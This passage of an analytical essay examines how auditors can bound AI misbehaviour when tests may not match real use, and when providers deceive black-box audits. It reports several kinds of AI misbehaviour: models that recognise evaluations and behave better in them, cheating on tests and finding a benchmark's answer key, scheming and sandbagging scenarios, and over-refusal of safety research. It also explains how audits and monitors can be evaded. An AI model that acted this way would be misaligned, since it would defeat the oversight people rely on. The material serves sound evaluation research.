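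The second column gives my reading of what each treatment must assume to measure the model's honest ability. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. The highest figure is about 24 times as long. A reader who saw only one of these figures could not tell how much it depended on METR's scoring rule.

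METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tests. All three figures also count undetected cheating as honest success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends on this other evidence.

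METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. But it said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Limiting the size of the violation

The most cautious range is often too wide to be useful. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, let researchers choose an assumption between perfectly parallel trends and no assumption at all. They build on work by Manski and Pepper, who studied American gun laws and used the largest departure from parallel trends before a law to judge how large one might be afterwards. Rambachan and Roth turn this into a rule with an adjustable number M̄. If δₜ is the gap between the two groups' trends at time t, and the policy begins after time 0, the change in the gap in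 any later period must satisfy

|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × (the largest such change before the policy).

If M̄ is 0, trends are exactly parallel after the policy. If it is 1, they can depart from parallel by no more than their largest departure before the policy. Suppose a study with one period on each side of the policy estimates an effect of 4, and the departure before the policy was 1. Ignoring statistical noise, the true effect is between 3 and 5 if M̄ is 1, and between 2 and 6 if M̄ is 2. The range first includes zero when M̄ reaches 4, so someone who doubts that the effect exists would have to argue that the departure after the policy was at least four times as large as the one before it.

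Researchers who expect the groups to drift apart smoothly can use a different rule, which limits how much the rate of drift can change from one period to the next. A limit of zero assumes that the earlier drift continued in a straight line. In the example, if the treated group had been gaining 1 per period, drift accounts for 1 of the estimated 4 and the policy accounts for 3. With a limit of 0.5, the effect is between 2.5 and 3.5. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes how to get a single estimate by assuming an exact shape for the trend, but recommends Rambachan and Roth's ranges when the data suggest that the shape is wrong.

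Rambachan and Roth also allow for statistical noise, including uncertainty about the departures before the policy. Noisy earlier data perversely make the ordinary check easier to pass, because almost any trend is then compatible with no difference. Under Rambachan and Roth's method, as *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out, more uncertainty about the earlier trends tends to widen the range, so poor data lead to a less confident conclusion.

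*How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?* (Mendez, 2026) applies the method to the Medicaid expansion. The basic estimate is that the expansion raised insurance coverage by 6.18 percentage points, and the data pass the ordinary check (P = 0.518). But the conclusion that coverage rose no longer holds once M̄ reaches a value between 1.5 and 2. People who know health policy can therefore discuss whether something else in 2014 might have disturbed the trends up to twice as much as anything in the preceding years.

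An auditor could use the same approach to extend test results to ordinary use. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of obviously artificial tests, 1.5% of more realistic ones, and 2% of the most realistic. The largest change between levels is 0.5 percentage points. If the rate changes by at most M̄ times that amount between the most realistic tests and ordinary use, the rate in ordinary use is at most 2% + 0.5M̄%. For a developer who can tolerate a rate of 4%, the safety claim holds if M̄ is at most 4, and outsiders can argue about whether a larger value is plausible.

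However, this method fails for the most worrying kind of model, a deceptive one that recognises all three kinds of test and never misbehaves in any of them. The largest observed change is then zero, so the estimated rate in use is also zero, whatever value the auditor chooses for M̄. The method assumes that the difference between tests and use is related to the differences among tests, which is false for a model that behaves well in every test but not in use. For such models the auditor needs a limit that does not depend on the observed differences, such as Santos-Grueiro's bound based on how much information the model has about its setting.

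### Checking only what the conclusion needs

Freedman argued that data cannot confirm assumptions like independence against every alternative. But a conclusion may be true even if the assumption behind it is false, in which case a researcher doesn't need to confirm all of it. Computer scientists have developed this idea for machine learning.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, consider programs that learn to classify examples when an adversary has given some of them the wrong labels. Many of these programs have guaranteed accuracy only if the examples follow a particular distribution, such as the Gaussian, or bell curve, in many dimensions. No test can establish this from a finite number of examples under the usual strict measures of distance between distributions. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore pair each learning program with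 a test that must meet two requirements:

- It is unlikely that the test accepts the data and the learning program then fails to deliver its guaranteed accuracy.
- If the examples really do follow the assumed distribution, the test will probably accept them.

Both requirements allow the test to accept a distribution that isn't Gaussian, as long as the learning program still works.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan found a practical test for one important class of rules, halfspaces. A halfspace computes a weighted sum of an example's features and accepts the example if the total exceeds a threshold, as a bank might do with a credit score. The test calculates averages from the data, such as the average of each feature, of its square, and of the products of a few features, and compares them with the values for a Gaussian. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that if these averages are close enough, the learning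 program will work even if the distribution differs from a Gaussian in other ways. At any fixed level of accuracy, the total time for testing and learning grows only as a power of the number of features. The power is smaller for learning alone, but other researchers later closed that gap.

For some classes of rules, however, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any such test must take far longer than the learning itself. One is the class of monotone rules, in which raising an input can never change a yes to a no. With n inputs, ignoring constants and the level of accuracy, learning takes about 2^√n steps, but learning with a test takes about 2ⁿ. With 100 inputs, that is about a thousand steps versus about 10³⁰. A researcher may therefore have a fast method that works if its assumption is true, but no feasible way to find out whether they can trust its results.

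Auditors can also look for the weakest assumption that would support their conclusion. Suppose a judge model has read 10,000 records of an agent's work from the past month and cleared all of them. The auditor can estimate how many violations it missed by having people read a random sample of these records. This doesn't require showing that the judge is reliable in general, which would mean testing it on every kind of violation. If people read 300 records and find no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 10,000 contain one. This holds even if the judge is poor and the agent is dishonest, as long as the records are accurate and the readers recognise a violation when they see it.

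The conclusion is also narrower, because it covers only last month's work. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's guarantee is similarly limited because it assumes that all the examples are independent draws from one distribution. To say anything about next month, the auditor must assume that the agent will keep behaving as it did, which would be false if the agent was waiting for a better opportunity. A developer who can sample the records again every month needs this assumption only between samples.

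## Whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use

An auditor who reads a random sample of last month's records sees what an agent did in real use. Before release there are no such records, so evaluators run tests and assume that the model will later act as it did in them. Most audits of dispositions make this assumption, but a model that deceives its operators has a reason to act differently in tests than in use.

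### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of how far the premise fails. Take a task, such as tidying up a company's files, and a behaviour, such as deleting something without permission. An evaluator presents the task many times in settings that resemble tests, and the behaviour occurs at a rate t. The evaluator then presents the same task in settings that resemble ordinary use, and it occurs at a rate u. The Evaluation Differential is

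ED = t − u.

A model has a separate differential for each behaviour. If the behaviour is harmful, a negative differential is the worrying kind, because the tests understate the harm. The evaluator must score the same act the same way in both settings, because one who is stricter when scoring tests will find a differential even if the model behaves the same in both.

The definition does not mention what the model believes. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models' scores for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. This can happen without the models suspecting a test. If testers mostly ask questions and users mostly make statements, the tests will mislead in the same way.

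An average over both settings cannot reveal the differential. For example, one model might never misbehave in tests and always misbehave in use, giving a differential of −1, while another might misbehave half the time in both, giving a differential of 0. An evaluator who averages over equal numbers of runs in tests and in use will report 50% for both models, however many runs there are.

This result is weaker than Santos-Grueiro's theorem, because an evaluator who kept the two sets of runs separate would see the difference. But most evaluations contain no runs from ordinary use, so their average is t, which is compatible with any value of u.

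Vishwarupe and colleagues work through an example. A model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of cases in use. Other evidence suggests that the differential is about −0.20. The rate in use is then

u = t − ED = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25,

or two and a half times the limit. The claim fails if the differential is anywhere below 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the developer had a margin of only five percentage points. A model would produce these figures if it recognised four tests in five and never schemed in those, schemed a quarter of the time when it noticed nothing, and never mistook real use for a test.

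How much a differential matters depends on what the developer wants to claim, so Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims into four classes.

| Class | Typical claim | What the auditor can still say |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | The model can do this, or does it no more often in use than in tests that encourage it | The claim stands, within the conditions of the test |
| ED-degraded | The model does this in 5% of cases in use | The test limits the plausible rates but does not support a single figure |
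| ED-inverted | The model does this in at most 10% of cases in use, but the differential is large enough to break the limit | The claim holds only for tests |
| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the differential | The claim is weak until someone finds the missing evidence |

One test can support claims in different classes. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the style of some questions that they came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the model's score as sound evidence of what it can do under those conditions, but as weak evidence of how well it does research for real users, whose questions have no answer key. The differential is probably positive here, because the test makes the model look better at research than it is.

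### How often models recognise a test

In January 2026 Apollo Research did preliminary testing on two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often included remarks that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's system card, the report released with the model, includes Apollo's statement that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo did not know how likely its tests were to detect misalignment if it was present, so a pass would have been weak evidence that the model was aligned.

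The same system card reports AISI's tests of an early version of the model, which took place over three working days. The model mentioned evaluation in 2.3% of AISI's interactions, compared with 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% and 62% for the older models. The model was better than the older ones at recognising AISI's tests, though an evaluator who counted only its remarks would have concluded that it was worse.

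Opus 4.6 also identified a single interaction as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 15% for the older models. This is weaker evidence than a choice between two conversations, because calling more things evaluations would raise this figure but would not help a model choose between the two.

Evaluation awareness is hard to reduce to one number. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating it as several partly related phenomena. A model may be able to recognise a test if asked, may consider without being asked that it might be in one, and may or may not mention this.

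Anthropic has tried to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn the model's activations into an English description, and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description presumably captures much of what the activations contain. In a blackmail test, some descriptions included a suspicion that the scenario was constructed, although the model had not voiced one.

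The descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share for training. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so it looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

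The comparison also does not separate the effect of being tested from the effect of programming, because SWE-bench problems involve both and many chatbot conversations involve neither. Real programming sessions would make a better comparison. Even an accurate figure would show only that the model recognised the test. A model may know that a software problem comes from a benchmark and still solve it exactly as it would for a customer, so Vishwarupe and colleagues class claims about the model's programming ability in use as undetermined.

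A model's output is a poor guide to which tests it has recognised. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found an internal signal in each of six open-weight models that distinguished test prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test. Prompt by prompt, the correlation between the signal and the judge's score never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a randomly chosen signal correlated with the score just as strongly. Discarding the runs in which the output mentions testing may therefore leave most of the recognised tests in the sample.

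The broadest comparison is *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which asked 12 models whether each of 746 records was a test. Of these records, 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use. The paper reports the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

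Small choices in the method affected these results. Li and colleagues chose from 20 questions, such as whether the requester already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes worked badly on another, so they selected up to five for each model. Every model rated records produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model that produced a record accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, although it does not indicate whether the record is a test.

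Li and colleagues treat a model's score as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly. They acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested this. A model could pretend not to recognise tests so that evaluators would trust them, which makes this way of measuring evaluation awareness a circular audit too. A high score is more reliable than a low one, because a model cannot tell tests from ordinary use that well by accident.

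For more recent models, developers mostly report how often the models mention being tested. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* compared the developer's safety tests with real traffic and found that Beam mentioned testing about as often in both, except in tests of attempts to get past its safeguards. This suggests that most of the tests were not obviously artificial. The developer notes that a model may be aware of being tested without mentioning it.

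### Whether recognition changes behaviour

OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' reasoning to test whether recognising an evaluation affects their behaviour (Hobbhahn, 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). A model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers removed its remarks about being evaluated, and less often when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had contained none. The effects were statistically clear, but the behaviour did not change completely. Hobbhahn suggests that the models may have had several aims at once, or that removing the visible remarks left some awareness behind.

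The experiments show that the remarks affect behaviour, but not exactly how. A remark about a grader might improve a model's behaviour because it implies that someone is watching, or because it brings the rules into the model's reasoning. Either way, tests that prompt more of these remarks than real use does will make a model look safer than it is.

This makes it harder to tell whether safety training has worked. The same project trained models not to scheme, after which they misbehaved less often in tests, but some of the training at least doubled their evaluation awareness. Awareness rose even when the researchers first removed training examples that mentioned evaluation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If training raises the share it recognises from 20% to 60%, the measured rate of misbehaviour will fall from 8% to 4%, although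 the model is no safer in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the reduction OpenAI and Apollo measured cannot by itself establish a lasting reduction in misbehaviour during use.

Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Hobbhahn reports that awareness rose from 2% in an early version of a larger model to 20.6% in a later one, and he attributes the rise to reinforcement learning for capabilities. The later version regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it.

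However, a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it, and an honest model has no reason to. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues on the compliance gap, the difference in how readily a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and when it does not. The gap exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models. The paper also cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, in which remarks about evaluation had only a limited effect on behaviour.

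Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. A test will then overstate the danger, which may waste the developer's time but won't give false reassurance.

Evaluators sometimes see the same behaviour in tests and in use. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. It also refused to help AISI's own staff format the descriptions of those tests, and at first refused to help with a project to make models say, during evaluations, that they were in real use. But the rates may differ. Anthropic reproduced the refusals around 60% of the time with its Claude 4.5 models, although none of its employees had reported such obstacles in their work, beyond occasionally having to reword a request. Anthropic thinks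 the models were reacting to wording common in attempted misuse, such as a long justification before the request. The tests may have contained more of this wording than ordinary work does.

These results are good evidence that recognition often makes little difference. They are less helpful to an auditor judging one particular model, which might resemble the five exceptions more than the other 20. Assuming it doesn't would be circular, because a deceptive model is the kind most likely to act on what it recognises. The auditor could instead repeat the OpenAI and Apollo experiments on that model. If adding and removing remarks about evaluation didn't change its behaviour, the auditor could trust a pass more, though the model might still be aware in ways the remarks didn't reveal.

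An auditor who knows how often a model recognises tests can also calculate how badly they could mislead. Let r be the share of tests it recognises, and suppose that it acts in the others as it would in use. In the worst case, all its violations come from the tests it didn't recognise, so the rate in use is at most

t/(1 − r).

If the model misbehaves in 5% of tests and recognises 26% of them as tests, its rate of misbehaviour in use is at most 6.8%. If it recognises 80%, the limit rises to 25%, as in the example from Vishwarupe and colleagues. Modest recognition therefore distorts the estimate only a little. But the calculation assumes that the recognised tests would have been no more tempting than the rest, which is doubtful because the most dramatic scenarios are often the easiest to recognise. It also requires a reliable value of r, the share of tests the model recognises. *Towards Understanding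 Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a lower limit on r.

### Remedies and what they assume

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's attempt to do this. AISI started with Petri, a program in which one language model plays the user and makes up the results when the tested model uses a tool. By default, Petri often invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. AISI therefore reconstructed the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and simulated a version of it working as a research assistant inside Anthropic.

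To test whether models could tell its simulation from real use, AISI summarised the tasks in records of its own work with Claude Code and ran the same tasks in the simulation. It then showed models a real record and a simulated one and asked which was the evaluation. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Because the tasks matched, any clue had to come from the environment, and AISI seems to have removed most of those clues.

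The researchers then used the simulation to test whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. The tasks included preparing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and each gave the tested model a chance to do poor work on purpose. The researchers found no sabotage. A judge model flagged some cases, but people who read a sample of them found only false alarms. Models could still distinguish these tests from AISI's real records, often because the tasks were more sensitive and had higher stakes.

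Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion that it is being tested may not matter. If the same tasks occur in real use, they will arouse the same suspicion there, so the tests will still be representative. This argument assumes that tests and real use contain the same mix of tasks, rather than that the model doesn't suspect a test. That assumption is easier to check, but it was false for AISI's own records, which contained ordinary programming work. It may become more accurate for AI companies, since AISI expects them to use models more and more for research (*Investigating models for misalignment*).

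Realism also depends on what the model finds plausible. Hobbhahn says that models in OpenAI's o4-mini series would not believe in a successor called o4 or o5, so Apollo had to rewrite a scenario until they accepted it. Evaluators can go wrong by revising a test until the model stops commenting on it. In AISI's tests, the model playing the user could return to an earlier point and try again if the tested model became suspicious. Counting only the final attempts might select runs in which the tested model was suspicious without saying so. Souly and colleagues report the final attempts, all attempts and the average separately, and expect this selection effect to be small for current models.

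Evaluators can replay real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. In a method that Li and colleagues attribute to researchers at OpenAI, evaluators delete the last answer from a real conversation and have a new model write another. The user's request is authentic, but the earlier answers came from a different model, and the new model may detect this. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages, the original model's identity still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the records seemed. They recommend using conversations from models in the same family as the new one.

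Replay also assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. This is reasonable for everyday requests, and replay is a good way to measure common faults such as flattery or false claims about finished work. It is less useful for finding out what a more capable model would do with opportunities its predecessors never had.

Another remedy is steering, which changes the model's internal state so that it is less likely to identify its situation as a test. Researchers find a pattern of activations that accompanies a concept, then add or subtract it while the model runs. Anthropic suppressed such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Hobbhahn, suppressing one associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention evaluation much less and misbehave more.

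Steering has also worked where researchers knew the right answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, optional labels for the kind of data a program handles, only when it thought it was being evaluated. Steering it towards ordinary use made it add them less often.

An auditor who relies on steering must assume that the internal pattern being changed represents the model's belief that it is in a test, and that changing it does little else. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports experiments in which supposed internal detectors of test awareness responded mostly to the structured format typical of benchmarks. Subtracting such a pattern might make a test look less like a multiple-choice exam without making the model think the situation was real. Strong steering can also damage a model, and Heidari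 and colleagues found that one of their steered models sometimes returned empty answers. An auditor could check for damage by steering the model with random patterns of the same strength. If these raised misbehaviour as much as the chosen pattern did, test awareness would be a poor explanation for the increase.

Developers can also monitor the model after release, when they no longer have to imitate real use. They must assume that the monitor recognises violations and that the model does not wait to misbehave until it is unmonitored. They also have to tolerate some harm, because the monitor can only find violations that have happened or are under way. This may be acceptable for rude answers or careless programming, but a single catastrophic act would be detected too late.

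### When the regress stops

To estimate the Evaluation Differential, an auditor needs the rate of misbehaviour in use. If the auditor simulates use, the model may recognise the simulation as another test. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 20% of the time when it does not would then misbehave about 1% of the time in the simulation, and the auditor would underestimate the rate in use.

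| Setting | How often the model thinks it is a test | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 90% | 2.9% |
| Simulated use | 70% | 6.7% |
| Real use | 5% | 19.1% |

The auditor compares the first two rows and finds a differential of about −4 percentage points, when the true figure is −16. On this account of behaviour, the differential between two settings is proportional to the difference in how often the model classifies them as tests. If the model classified the simulation as a test as often as it did the ordinary test, the auditor would find a differential of zero, however differently the model behaved in real use.

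Telling a model that it is in real use is not enough to convince it. In experiments for *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were falsely told this still put the probability that they were being evaluated at between 15% and 55%. The probabilities were similar or higher when the models were not told this.

The auditor can check the simulation, but each check relies on its own assumption. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend asking people to distinguish test records from simulated use without being told which is which, then removing suspicious cues one at a time to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They concede that a model may detect cues that people miss. The auditor could ask the model instead, but would then have to trust its answer.

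The regress stops when the auditor compares the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, because the auditor then no longer needs to know what the model believed. The safety property concerns what the model does in use, whatever it thinks is happening. If the model wrongly suspects a test in 5% of real conversations and behaves better in them, those conversations are still part of its behaviour in use.

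To compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, a developer can record all the model's work in use and later choose records at random to examine. Because the developer chooses after the work is done, the model can't behave better only when it will be examined, as a factory can run more cleanly on days when it knows inspectors will measure its emissions. A model that knows the developer records everything may behave better, but the improvement is real while the recording continues. For an unreleased model, the developer could start with a small group of real users and assume that later users will do similar work. The developer will find a violation only if it is common enough to appear in the sample and visible to the people who read the records.

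An auditor does not always need a full comparison of the model's behaviour in tests and in use. A proven violation is enough to show that the model can commit one. Test results can also support an upper limit on the rate of violations in use, if there is good reason to think that the tests made violations at least as likely as use would. If the model's signals about its setting carry very little information, Santos-Grueiro's bound limits how much its behaviour can differ between tests and use.

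Some claims are about situations that don't occur in ordinary use, so there is no behaviour in use to compare with the tests. A developer may want to know whether a model would sabotage its successor's safety training if nobody could check its work, but a sensible developer never puts a model in that position. Vishwarupe and colleagues class such claims as undetermined. The developer can keep the model out of those situations or rely on controls that would stop it there, but can't use its good behaviour in tests to establish what it would do.

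## Black-box audits of a provider that wants to pass

A model's provider can also behave differently under audit, even if the model cannot recognise a test. A provider that knows which requests come from a black-box auditor can change the answers or have a different model produce them.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were looking for scams in Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam ads it found. This made its platforms appear to have fewer scam ads than they did.

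An audit that assumes a provider's answers are honest is circular, because a provider with a violation to hide has the strongest motive to falsify them. Researchers have developed the theory of auditing such providers mainly for fairness, which they can express as a number.

### How few answers a provider has to change

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. The model satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of applicants in each of two groups, such as men and women. The auditor sends the bank some applications and fails the bank if the two groups' approval rates differ by more than a tolerance ε.

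Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by 1 divided by the number of applications from that group. To hide a true gap d, the bank must therefore change at least

(d − ε) × n_min

answers, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit. Suppose the auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from each group, and the gap is 11 percentage points when the tolerance is 10. The bank has to hide a gap of 0.01, which takes only two changed answers. If the smaller group had 40 applications, one would be enough.

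The auditor could try to catch the bank with canaries, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already knows from elsewhere. If the bank can't recognise the canaries and changes m of its n answers, the probability that at least one of k canaries reveals a change is

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

With two answers in 400 changed, five canaries would catch the bank 2.5% of the time, and 50 canaries 22% of the time.

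Safety audits can be even easier to fake. If a developer claims that its model never copies itself without permission, but the model does so in one of 320 test runs, the developer only has to fake the result of that run.

### Ruling out candidate models

A provider could also answer honestly during the audit and replace the model afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, assume that the new model must still give the recorded answers to the auditor's queries, since the auditor could expose any difference by asking again. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate is accurate for every model the provider could switch to under this constraint. In symbols, if H(S) is the set of candidate models that give the recorded answers to the queries S, μ(h) is the gap under model h, and μ̂ is the auditor's estimate, then

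max |μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε, over all h in H(S),

where ε is now the error that the auditor will accept.

A random sample does not guarantee this. Suppose 2,000 women apply for loans, and the auditor queries a random 1,000 and finds that the bank approves half of them. Half is a good estimate of the current model's approval rate for women. But if the bank can switch to a model that keeps those answers and approves all or none of the other 1,000, the rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

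An auditor who knows what kind of model the bank uses can do much better. Suppose the bank approves everyone whose credit score is above a cutoff, and the auditor knows the cutoff is one of four values.

| Cutoff | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| 560 | 2 points |
| 600 | 4 points |
| 640 | 11 points |
| 680 | 12 points |

The auditor wants to know the gap to within one point, and asks whether the bank would approve an applicant with a score of 620. If the bank refuses, the cutoff must be 640 or 680, so the auditor reports a gap of 11.5 points, which is off by at most half a point. If the bank approves, the cutoff must be 560 or 600, so the auditor reports a gap of 3 points, which is off by at most one point. One query is enough because the bank can still switch between the two remaining cutoffs, but that won't make the estimate wrong by more than a point.

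Yan and Zhang's general procedure works the same way. The auditor keeps a list of candidates and stops when the candidates' largest and smallest gaps differ by no more than 2ε. Until then, the auditor chooses the query that will leave the fewest further queries to make if the bank gives the less helpful answer, then removes every candidate that disagrees with the answer received. Yan and Zhang prove that no procedure without random choices needs fewer queries in the worst case, but finding the best next query is computationally intractable, so they also provide an approximate method.

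*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) adapts the approach to more than two groups. Each query contains one person from every group, and the auditor never sees the model's prediction for any individual. This limits how much the auditor can learn about a proprietary model beyond its fairness.

### Models that can fit any answers

The procedure works because one answer carries information about others. If the bank refuses an applicant with a score of 620, it must also refuse everyone with a lower score. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, ask what happens when the provider's model is flexible enough to produce any combination of answers. An answer about one applicant then rules out nothing about the rest. If the auditor has queried shares s₁ and s₀ of the two groups, the range of gaps that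 the provider could switch to has a width of

2 − (s₁ + s₀).

Before the audit, the gap can be anything from −1 to 1, so the width is 2. After the auditor queries 10% of each group, the width is still 1.8. The formula depends only on the number of queries from each group, so no choice of queries can do better than a random one.

Real models cannot fit every possible combination, so Godinot and colleagues tested four types of model on three datasets, querying 10% of the data. More flexible models could produce a wider range of gaps after the audit. On two of the datasets, the range for the most flexible models was close to its maximum.

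The most accurate versions were mostly easy to audit, which helps if the provider is honest. But a dishonest provider could choose the version that was hardest to audit and, in most cases, lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness such a provider can add after an audit of B queries. Let N be the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the provider reversed them, and s_max the size of the larger group. The provider can increase the gap by at least

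(N − B)/s_max.

Suppose each group has 500 applicants, and the bank approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other. It could widen the gap by approving the 200 applicants it refused in the first group and refusing the 250 it approved in the second, a total of N = 450 decisions. If the auditor uses all 100 of its queries on these applicants, the bank can still reverse the other 350 decisions, raising the gap by 70 percentage points, from 10 to 80. Verma and colleagues found smaller increases in experiments with ordinary models, which cannot reverse arbitrary decisions.

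### Checking answers against prior knowledge

An auditor can also look for signs that the provider has tampered with its answers during the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the auditor collect a dataset with known correct answers. The auditor then checks whether the provider's answers are fair and whether they are accurate enough to have come from a serious attempt at the task.

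The provider must not know this dataset. If it does, it can look for answers that are both fair and accurate enough, and send those. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this always works if any such answers exist. Such answers usually exist, because otherwise the auditor would know the provider was unfair without running an audit.

If the dataset is secret, the provider's best strategy is to change as few of its real answers as possible. The auditor's chance of catching the provider depends on how far the auditor's correct answers are from the nearest fair set of answers, compared with the inaccuracy the auditor will accept. If the correct answers are perfectly fair, the chance is zero, because the smallest change that makes the provider's answers fair does not move them further from the correct ones. If the nearest fair set is only just accurate enough, the auditor is certain to catch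 the provider. Between these extremes, the calculation assumes that the provider is equally likely to have any of the models the auditor considers plausible.

On difficult tasks, the auditor has to accept many mistakes, which gives the provider room to cheat. Suppose the auditor accepts error rates up to 20% because the best known models are wrong that often, and the bank's model is wrong 15% of the time. The bank can replace 20 of its 400 answers with wrong ones and still pass the accuracy check. If the two groups are the same size, that is enough to hide a gap of 10 points.

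Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with photographs of celebrities and employment records from the US census. They increased the number of audit queries from 100 to 5,000 and measured how much unfairness a provider could hide. When the task was to predict whether someone was smiling, the amount fell to zero. In the three other cases, which were harder to predict, the provider could still hide some unfairness.

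This audit relies on the assumption that an honest provider's answers would be close to the auditor's secret ones, rather than on trust in the provider. The auditor can partly check this assumption by training models on the same task and measuring their accuracy. Verifying that the dataset is still secret is harder. The provider may also have similar data of its own and could use it to guess much of what the auditor expects.

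### Comparing two sources

A provider that deceives auditors usually wants its customers to keep getting the original answers. An auditor who poses as a customer can therefore compare those answers with the ones the provider gives auditors. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, develop this idea for platforms that give regulators a special interface for audits.

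They measure fairness by the ratio of the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and require a ratio of at least 0.8. If the true ratio is μ, the favoured group's rate is Y, and the platform turns a share γ of the other group's refusals into approvals, the auditor measures a ratio of

μ(1 − γ) + γ/Y.

In the main simulation, a model predicts whether people earn over $50,000, and women receive favourable predictions at only 0.24 times the rate men do. Suppose the rates were 12% for women and 50% for men. If the audit interface changed 32% of the women's unfavourable predictions to favourable ones, the women's rate would rise to about 40%, or 0.8 times the men's. In the simulation, 32% was also the threshold beyond which an auditor who saw only the audit interface would wrongly pass the platform.

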